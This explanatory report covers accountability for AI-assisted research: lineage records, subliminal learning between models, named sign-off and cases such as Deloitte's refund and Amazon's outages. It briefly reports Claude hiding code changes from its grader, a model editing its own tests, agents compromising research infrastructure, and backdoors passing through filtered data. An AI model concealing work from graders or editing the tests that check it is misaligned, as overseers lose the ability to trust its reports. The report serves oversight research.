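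Unlike the usage totals, the interviews connect AI to a particular product. But they depend on memory, and the participants in Kim and colleagues' study changed their accounts of who had done what after looking at their own conversations. If OpenAI kept the conversations in which the insights first appeared, it could check the researchers' accounts against them.

### Figures for safety research alone

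OpenAI publishes one measure of safety research separately from other research. EconoTimes reports that contributions to "Safety & Alignment", counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among the research areas OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

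The count indicates where researchers directed their effort. It doesn't record all the time they worked or show how much of the work agents did. EconoTimes reports success rates by type of task and length of time, so the rates don't show whether agents are better or worse at safety research than at other work.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its models lead. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time people spend on that type of work, and the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

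A single index for all research can hide differences between its parts. If building and running safety tests takes up 5% of working time, the total could be 26% whether Claude led all of that work or none of it. Using Claude as a rater also brings back the problem with Opus 4.6's tests. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high, and a later version with a different tendency could change the trend. Anthropic could estimate the error by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

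### Measures that bear on accountability

These totals were not designed to help an outsider find out who should be held responsible for a faulty test. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures that companies could use, several of which would help with this. They are mainly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, which can grow as agents produce more work to check.

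Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how much AI speeds up each kind of task and comparing the answers across teams. If people who train models reported a large gain and people who test them reported a small one, the company might be producing risks faster than it could study them. Such surveys are cheap, and the results are not very commercially sensitive. But people misjudge how much AI helps them, and they may stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

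Another survey would cover AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. For each decision, the people involved would record whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also describe how they had overseen it. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the existing approval process, to tie the answers to a specific decision and the people who made it. For Opus 4.6, the answers might have shown whether the executives who approved the release had relied on an analysis by the model they were judging.

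This information is harder to collect accurately. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a company first has to define which decisions count as high-stakes. The company may also be reluctant to publish answers that reveal its strategy.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how well review works by taking random samples of AI-made work, such as code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped the reviewer, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. The company could then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

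Suppose reviewers glance at 400 changes and find defects in 20 (5%), and study another 100 closely and find defects in 10 (10%). The second rate may be higher because close review found problems that a glance would miss, or because the company sent the most difficult changes for close review. Neither would mean that close review made the code worse. A fairer test would randomly assign similar changes to the two levels of review and count the defects that surfaced after the merge. Even this could miss some mistakes, since existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, as Chan and colleagues note.

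The faulty grading script would appear in these records as a serious defect found three months after the merge. If the company had also recorded that the reviewer only glanced at the code, it could look for similar mistakes in other changes reviewed just as briefly.

Companies could also list what AI systems may do without human approval. The list might cover changing production code, starting training runs, releasing models and opening sensitive data. It would also be useful to include whether a model may change the code that tests it. Chan and colleagues warn that actual practice may differ from such a list, because managers may grant exceptions easily or people may approve requests without properly reviewing them. An audit trail could show how often practice differed from the list.

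The next table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed for these four measures. It separates general totals and surveys from information about a particular result or decision.

| Measure | Totals and surveys | Records tied to a result or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on AI | Anthropic: 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. OpenAI: 101 people on the value of agents | OpenAI: interviews about the ideas behind two models |
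| AI use in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI: planning as a share of agents' output | Anthropic: who set the safety standard for Opus 4.6. OpenAI: dates and effects of restrictions on training |
| Defects by level of review | OpenAI: success rates by type and length of task | Anthropic: Opus 4.6's work on its own tests, without a list of changes. OpenAI: revision history for mathematics papers |
| Permission lists | No list in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disclosure or OpenAI's September report | Anthropic: an example of Claude asking before it deployed a repair |

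OpenAI's account of its training restrictions is the most detailed record of a decision in the table. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. In the account, OpenAI writes that people still decide whether to scale, pause or release its systems, but it does not say who made these decisions or whether AI analysis informed them.

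The mathematics papers come closest to a public record of defects. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Readers can follow these changes in a public history, but to calculate the effect of review, they would also need to know how carefully each manuscript was checked before release.

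In an example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This shows how responsibility can be divided in one case. A permission list would show whether Claude must always ask.

The best-known figure from Google, that AI generates 75% of its new code, does not fit any row of the table. Chan and colleagues also describe Google DeepMind's safety framework, which recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. This rule applies when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and it does not record which models worked on which tests.

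### Not published and not tracked

A laboratory may have records that it has not published. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other projects.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR examined internal data and test scores for unreleased models at Anthropic and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The Rundown AI adds that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the public version therefore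 cannot check how well that evidence supports the estimate.

OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all agent use, which suggests that its tools did not measure some of that use. Publishing more of the data it collected would not fill this gap.

A company that uses agents has to decide which files they can open and which commands they can run, so its software settings already contain part of a permission list. Someone still has to collect the settings from each team and translate them into terms an outsider can understand. If the company doesn't keep old settings, it may be unable to establish what an agent could do on the day of an incident.

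Defect records are harder to create afterwards. A company can look for bugs in old code, but it usually can't find out how carefully someone reviewed each change unless the reviewer recorded it at the time. It also needs to know which changes AI wrote. Chan and colleagues list a way to tag AI-made work among the main things companies would have to build.

Anthropic already has a system that attributes individual lines of code to Claude, which it used to estimate that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. If the system also covers the evaluation code from early 2026, Anthropic could publish the number of changes Claude made to the tests for Opus 4.6 and a list of the affected tests, without revealing any of the code.

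## Tracking what models contribute to training other models

A fault in training can become part of the model. If that model then writes training data for its successor, the fault may spread. To find every affected model, a company needs a record of each model's lineage, meaning which earlier models contributed to it and how.

### Where earlier models enter training

Most language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller datasets, practice tasks and feedback to turn the model into a useful assistant.

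Developers use earlier models in both stages. Some models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Others filter data, for instance by rating web pages so that software can drop the worst. Models also build practice tasks, such as a broken program with tests that a correct fix would pass. When the new model attempts these tasks, an earlier one may grade its answers. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common.

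When a grader misses something, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports, in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, that Claude sometimes tried to pass training exercises by hiding code changes from its automated grader. Whenever this worked, the reward would have reinforced the concealment.

Anthropic has relied on feedback from models since at least 2022, when it published a training method based on a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model answered requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices supplied the reward for further training. People wrote the principles, but a model made the thousands of judgements about which answer was less harmful.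 Anthropic still describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution.

Models can also affect training without supplying data or feedback. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) calls the new model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers had Codex monitor the training run, track patterns throughout it and propose fixes. Codex also built applications for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones.

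The word "itself" covers several different models. An early version differs from the released one, and Codex is a product that can run more than one model. OpenAI's account therefore does not identify which model proposed a particular fix, or whether anyone adopted it. These details can matter because, as Chan and colleagues point out, keeping a large training run going can involve rules of thumb and changes made on the fly. If an engineer accepts an agent's advice to change a setting halfway through a run, the change may affect the finished model but will not appear in any list of its training data.

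### Subliminal learning

Experiments on "subliminal learning" that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 suggest that a company can miss an earlier model's faults even if it inspects the data that model wrote. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained another model, the student, on what was left. The student often became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

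According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original experiments produced the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that anyone can download. Later work extended the effect to more serious traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, and better letter counting. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

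Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could survive several generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen to prefer owls and asked each for 30,000 number lists. They discarded any output containing anything except digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest, had that copy write the next set of numbers, and repeated the process until the tenth generation.

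The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. Between those two generations, it fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value at each step. Untreated Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because few of their outputs failed the filter, so other teachers might show a different rate of decline.

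The leading explanation depends on the two models having the same starting point. A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and training moves the teacher's by Δ. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a small training step δ towards the teacher's outputs satisfies

δ · Δ ≥ 0

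This means the student's step does not point away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. In the experiments, the effect appeared only when the student and teacher had the same base model or base models that behaved very similarly.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but can occur without one. They tested small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they counted how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

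| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

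The percentages come from a search over many training settings, so they are not the chance of transfer in an ordinary training run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer through number lists between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and concluded that none occurred. The largest rise for any of its three animals was 1.3 percentage points. But number lists may be an unusually poor means of transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that found transfer between model families through filtered natural-language text, which is closer to what developers use.

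The filters missed a signal that lay partly in which numbers the teacher preferred. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These artificial lists preserved 40–92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A filter that removes animal words, or even all words, would leave those frequencies intact. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text destroyed the signal, so what carries the signal probably differs between models.

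Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it does, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all the parameters of a small Pythia model. None of these experiments reproduces the training of a commercial model, which would mix one teacher's outputs with data from many other sources, so they don't show that commercial models routinely pick up hidden traits. They do show that a clean-looking dataset is weak evidence that the model that generated it had no unwanted traits, especially if the teacher and student share a base model.

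Testing models' behaviour can't fully replace a record of their history either. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same bias could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where the bias had appeared in the teachers' training documents.

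### What to record

A usable lineage record identifies the data, the models that made and checked it, and the training that used it. Suppose that the company with the faulty grading script had also used version 3 of the script to select training data. A model called Ash solved mathematics problems, the script marked the solutions, and the company kept those that passed. The record might look like this:

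| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generating model and version | Ash, snapshot 12, trained from base model 4 |
| Instructions | The full prompt, with the settings for generating answers |
| Filters | Removal of duplicates, which left 52,000 of 60,000 answers |
| Grader | Grading script, version 3, which passed 40,000 answers |
| Dataset version | Dataset P, version 1, with its digital fingerprint |
| Training runs | Birch, run 7 |
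| Owner | The employee who approved the dataset for training |

The record should include the base model because subliminal learning is strongest between models that share one. Counts of rejected outputs are also useful, because a sudden rise can be an early sign that something is wrong with the generating model. Vo and colleagues measured eight teacher models with a preference for owls. For two of them, the filter rejected about 98% of outputs, and one of these two had answered mostly in words instead of numbers.

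A dataset's creator can't know who will use it later, so the list of training runs that use it has to grow over time. The easiest way to maintain this list is to have each run record the exact version of every dataset it loads, and have software collect those records. Each run should also record which models graded answers, edited its code or monitored it, with a link to each change that people accepted. The hash chains that protect audit trails can also protect these records.

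### Tracing a faulty grader

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real fault of this kind, in which several of the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

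The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, goblin mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI says developers can reuse a model's rewarded answers as training examples, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. The company removed the reward that encouraged the habit, filtered creature words out of its training data and added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

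OpenAI could search for the word "goblin". Many faults have no such keyword, and then an investigator has to follow the lineage records. Suppose the company with the grading script has these records, and discovers that version 3 passes blank answers:

| Item | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|
| Dataset P, version 1 | Ash's answers; grader version 3 |
| Birch | Dataset P, version 1 |
| Dataset Q | Answers written by Birch |
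| Cedar | Dataset Q; web text |
| Dataset P, version 2 | Ash's answers; grader version 4, which fixes the bug |
| Elm | Dataset P, version 2 |
| Fir | Practice problems; rewards from grader version 3 |

The search starts with a set A₀ that contains only grader version 3, and repeats one step:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ plus every item with a recorded input in Aₙ

The first step adds version 1 of Dataset P and Fir. Later steps add Birch, then Dataset Q, then Cedar, after which the set stops growing. Birch, Cedar and Fir may have learned to leave difficult questions blank. Ash wrote its answers before the script marked them, and Elm learned from the corrected selection, so neither is affected. If the company had searched only for training runs that used the script directly, it would have found Fir but missed Birch and Cedar.

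Suppose Birch had also debugged Elm's training code. If the records included that link, the search would add Elm too. A habit of leaving blanks is much less likely to spread through a code fix than through thousands of answers, so each link should record what the earlier model did. The investigator can then check the most likely routes first.

The search finds models that the fault could have reached, but the company still has to test whether it did. It could give Birch, Cedar and Fir the same hard questions and compare their blank answers with Ash's, using several sets of instructions in case the fault appears only under some of them. If Cedar has the fault, deleting the blank answers from Dataset Q and retraining might fix it. But Birch also wrote the rest of the dataset, so this is less certain to work if Birch and Cedar share a base model. Having Elm write a new dataset would be safer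 but cost more.

### What developers publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The deadline for older models is August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the standard form that companies must use. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

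On synthetic data, the developer must state:

- whether it, or someone acting for it, generated data with AI to train the model
- which kinds of data, such as text or images
- which general-purpose models on the market generated the data
- information about any other models that did so, including its own unreleased ones.

These questions cover training on another model's outputs and using feedback from models in reinforcement learning. They exclude models that clean or enrich data, and do not cover models that write training code or monitor runs. OpenAI would therefore not need to report Codex's work on the GPT-5.3-Codex training run. The form also does not require prompts, grader versions or the proportions of different data sources. The Commission designed the form largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and also sought to protect trade secrets.

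Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Many were hard to locate, so some of the 20 the lab listed as missing may exist.

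OpenAI names some of the models that generated training data for its newer models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5 and the whole o-series and GPT-4 families. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4. The first version of that summary is dated 29 July, three months after GPT-5.5 went on sale in the EU, although the Commission requires publication by the day of release. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before release, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

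These documents let an outsider connect the goblin case to a newer model, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had the habit and both wrote data for GPT-6 Astra. The outsider can't tell how much data the two models wrote, whether they wrote it before or after OpenAI's repairs, or what the filters removed. GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. All three lists begin with "including", so they may be incomplete. All three summaries use the same paragraph to describe "specialized internal and third-party models", without naming any.

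Anthropic discloses less about this. It says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 learned partly from "synthetic data generated by other models", and mentions classification and removing duplicates as ways of filtering data. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic's EU summary for that model does not list the models that generated synthetic data. It scored the section on synthetic and other data at 51% for transparency, compared with 93% for OpenAI in the lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. OpenAI's high score reflects how well it filled in the form, and even a perfect score would not let anyone do the search for Birch, Cedar and Fir.

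### Where lineage is lost

Some gaps would remain even if developers published everything they knew. A developer can record where and when it collected a web page, but if a model wrote the page, the developer usually can't find out which one, because pages rarely include that information. OpenAI collected web text for GPT-6 Astra until May 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, so some of that text probably came from OpenAI's own earlier models, through users who posted their output.

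Data that developers buy as human work can also contain model output. OpenAI, for example, pays experienced professionals to create training examples. Sehgal and colleagues found that many paid online workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, sometimes against the rules. A contract that requires human writing therefore does not guarantee that a human wrote the data.

Combining datasets loses further information. If two collections contain the same paragraph and software deletes one copy, the record of where that copy came from may be lost too. The EU form also lets developers describe a public dataset in general terms unless it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a collection of 290 billion tokens, possibly full of model outputs, could go unnamed.

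A developer that uses another company's model to generate data may know the product's name but not how that company trained it. The EU form calls for a link to the generating model's own summary, where one exists. A reader could in principle follow these links back through several generations of models, but only until they reach one without a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which it could not find a summary.

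Intermediate models are easy to lose because nobody outside the laboratory uses them. A laboratory may train a specialised model to write coding problems, use it for a month and delete it. If a fault appears later, the laboratory can read the problems but can't test the model that wrote them. The exact snapshot also matters, because Tang and colleagues found that some snapshots from a single training run passed on a preference much more effectively than others. Keeping each generating model's parameters while its descendants remain in use would take storage space, but it would let an investigator test the model.

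## Review and sign-off by a named person

A lineage record can show which employee approved a dataset, and an audit trail can show who merged a script. That person is meaningfully responsible only if they had the authority to refuse, knew enough to judge the work and had time to review it.

The grading script's reviewer would need to be able to delay the merge without being penalised. They would also need to know how the script should treat blank answers, have time to test some awkward cases, and preferably have seen the agent's instructions. A company can record evidence of all this, such as which version the reviewer opened, what they tested, what they left untested and how often they have rejected a change. If a reviewer approved all 400 changes in a quarter, the changes may all have been good, but the record doesn't show that the reviewer was able to reject one.

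One reason to always name a person in advance is that a model cannot answer for its work. If nobody signs, a court or regulator may have to pick someone afterwards, when colleagues have reasons to blame one another. Naming someone in advance may also improve the review, because when any of three engineers can approve a change, each may assume that another has read it. It also gives an investigator someone to interview. The Linux kernel documentation allows only humans to sign off and makes the submitter fully responsible for AI-written code.

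### The moral crumple zone

A named signer is also a convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

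One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

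A badly designed sign-off can put someone in this position. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click would record the driver's consent, but not whether the driver had looked at the next lane. Elish also discusses the "hand-off problem", in which a machine does the routine work and expects a person to take over when something unexpected happens. Google redirected its self-driving car programme because it decided this problem could not reasonably be solved. A reviewer of an agent's code faces a milder version of it if the agent is right 99 times out of 100.

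A code reviewer usually has more control than a plant operator, because a merge can wait until tomorrow. The term "crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, fits an employee with forty changes to approve by six o'clock much better than one who could have tested the code with blank answers and chose not to.

One reply to Elish's objection is to keep the signer's name and add the people who set the signer's workload and tools. Elish's account of Three Mile Island supports this, since it traces the operators' mistakes to interface designers, plant managers and lax regulators. But a long list of names can leave nobody answerable, a difficulty that Elish, following Helen Nissenbaum, calls the "problem of many hands". The company can reduce this problem by attaching each name to one decision:

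| Decision | Who answers for it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the grading script | The reviewer | The version, the checks and the time spent |
| Assign forty reviews a day | The reviewer's manager | The workload and any request for more time |
| Let the agent edit test code | Whoever set its permissions | The settings on that date and the reason |
| Skip the comparison with human graders | The manager who allowed it | The waiver and its expiry date |

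Elish studied public perceptions of blame in a few accidents, not legal liability, so the article does not establish how often signers take unfair blame. In one of its cases, the operators largely escaped blame. A radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Good records of tools and workloads could protect a signer in a similar way, provided investigators see them before people decide who is to blame.

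### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte Australia answered for a failed review of its report for the Australian government. The federal government hired the firm in December 2024 to check whether the system behind the government's compliance rules for welfare recipients worked as intended. The final report, which cost about A$440,000, is dated 4 July 2025.

Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the government a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include the list. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist, misused its argument.

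Deloitte had used specific AI tools to analyse computer code, with the department's agreement. Its staff had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. On 2 September, the firm told the Department of Finance that this second use had probably contributed to the errors, and that it had already explained their cause to the employment department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct its statement.

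Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the payment was made. The partial refund was about 22% of the contract's original value and was reported internationally, including in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

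A review under Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then corrected the citations and the summary of the court case. Deloitte said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. It called the review independent, although the officer who directed it worked for Deloitte. The firm also updated the report's methodology to record the AI analysis of code, but its list of revisions includes no similar entry about AI use for the citations.

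On 14 October, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the department. In the letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This fits Bovens's definition of accountability well, because the client could demand an explanation and get money back. But the letters do not show who reviewed the report, what they checked or whether they knew about the AI. The department blacked out the names of Deloitte's staff, which protected individuals from public blame. It is unclear whether a reviewer ignored the process or never had time to follow it. A reviewer could have found the invented works by looking up each citation, even without knowing that AI had produced them.

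### Amazon's outages

The causes of Amazon's outages in early March 2026 are more disputed. Four serious incidents hit its shopping site in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and that someone had removed the reference to generative AI from the later one.

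The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as already in force. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having any such requirement.

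Amazon's statement acknowledges one link to AI, in an incident where an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the cause of this one was "unrelated to AI". It blames a user error and says its systems let the effects spread too far.

NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a broader 90-day rule that required Amazon engineers working on 335 critical systems to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. If the rule applied to all changes, whether or not engineers had used AI to make them, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

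If Amazon's account of the wiki is right, a label on AI-written code would not have helped an investigator, because the AI gave advice but wrote no code. The investigator would have needed the conversation with the AI and the version of the wiki page it read. The deleted reference is also hard to interpret, because someone may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing finding. A document history that recorded the editor's name and reason would help show which it was.

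Amazon had a similar dispute over outages at its cloud division, AWS. GeekWire summarises a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two. Amazon acknowledged one limited interruption, in December 2025, and attributed it to access controls that a user had misconfigured. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool. The company then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers.

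Amazon's two explanations partly fit Elish's pattern, since both clear the AI tool and blame a user. But Amazon also accepted that its systems had let one error spread, and it added safeguards. In a note that CNBC obtained, Treadwell went further and acknowledged that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. His admission puts some of the responsibility on the managers who introduced the tools.

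Managers also influence how much time engineers have for review. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. Terkowitz admits that Amazon has sometimes measured teams by token use, code changes and reviews, and that such measures can do harm when they become targets. Counting reviews is especially risky because the easiest way to complete more of them is to read less. Terkowitz relies on engineers' sense of ownership to avoid these problems, which leaves much of the risk with the people whose work Amazon measures.

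### How much one person can review

OpenAI's September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday gives a rough idea of how quickly review can fill a person's day. If a is the number of agent-workdays and r is review time as a share of the agents' production time, the reviewer needs a × r of a workday. If review takes a tenth of production time, this is

3.1 × 0.1 = 0.31

or about two and a half hours of an eight-hour day. If it takes a third, the reviewer needs

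3.1 × 1/3 ≈ 1.03

which is more than the whole day, with no time left to plan work or give the agents new tasks. At OpenAI's later figure of 5.7, the same rates require 0.57 and 1.9 days.

Agent runtime is not the same as human output. One agent may run for hours while it waits for a test to finish and then change three lines, while another may write 2,000 lines in ten minutes. The calculation shows how the review load grows, but a company needs to measure how long its own reviews take.

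An estimate of review time can also start from how long a person would have needed to do the work. An engineer estimated that Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic would have taken a person four years. If review took a tenth of that time, one person would need almost five months to review them all. Unless many colleagues shared the reading, the reviewers probably relied on tests, read only a sample of the fixes, or spent much less time on each one.

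If review takes 0.31 of a workday each day and the reviewer has only 0.25 available, the backlog grows by more than one workday every month. Anthropic wrote in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck as the company produced more code. A manager can add reviewers, slow the agents down or accept lighter review for low-risk changes. Lighter review is reasonable if the manager signs for it. If the manager doesn't choose an option and the backlog grows, reviewers will probably start to skim, and nobody will be able to tell from their signatures.

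### How well people check

More time would help only if reviewers used it to find faults, and people can miss a lot even when they are looking. In tests by Dai and colleagues, human readers missed most of the altered agent records, and Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had paid for AI-assisted work they had forbidden. Neither task is the same as reviewing code. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Amazon's top security engineer complaining that "humans are not terribly consistent" when they approve AI decisions, but this is an opinion, not a measurement.

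Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Better models probably explain much of the fall, but staff would also intervene less if they checked less. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Someone in that position doesn't know enough about the work to sign it off, even if they have the authority to do so.

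A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults in a few changes, then removing any the reviewers miss before they reach users. The faults should include the subtle mistakes that agents make. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better evidence of review quality than a list of approvals.

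### Automated reviewers

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it is merged. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, before they reached users. These bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a substantial improvement.

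The analysis covered only bugs that had caused incidents, so the reviewer may catch more or less than a third of ordinary bugs. The analysis also left out false alarms, which determine how much human time the tool saves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches three of them but also flags 10% of the other 990. People would have to examine 102 warnings to find three bugs, and the other seven would get through.

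*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to catch rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. Using several kinds of checks together is safer than having one model write the code and a copy of it approve the result.

If a company lets an automated review tool replace human review, the person who made that decision should sign for it and know how often the tool misses serious faults. The engineer who wrote the change should not be solely responsible for it if someone else removed the human check.

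### Cheating that spreads among agents

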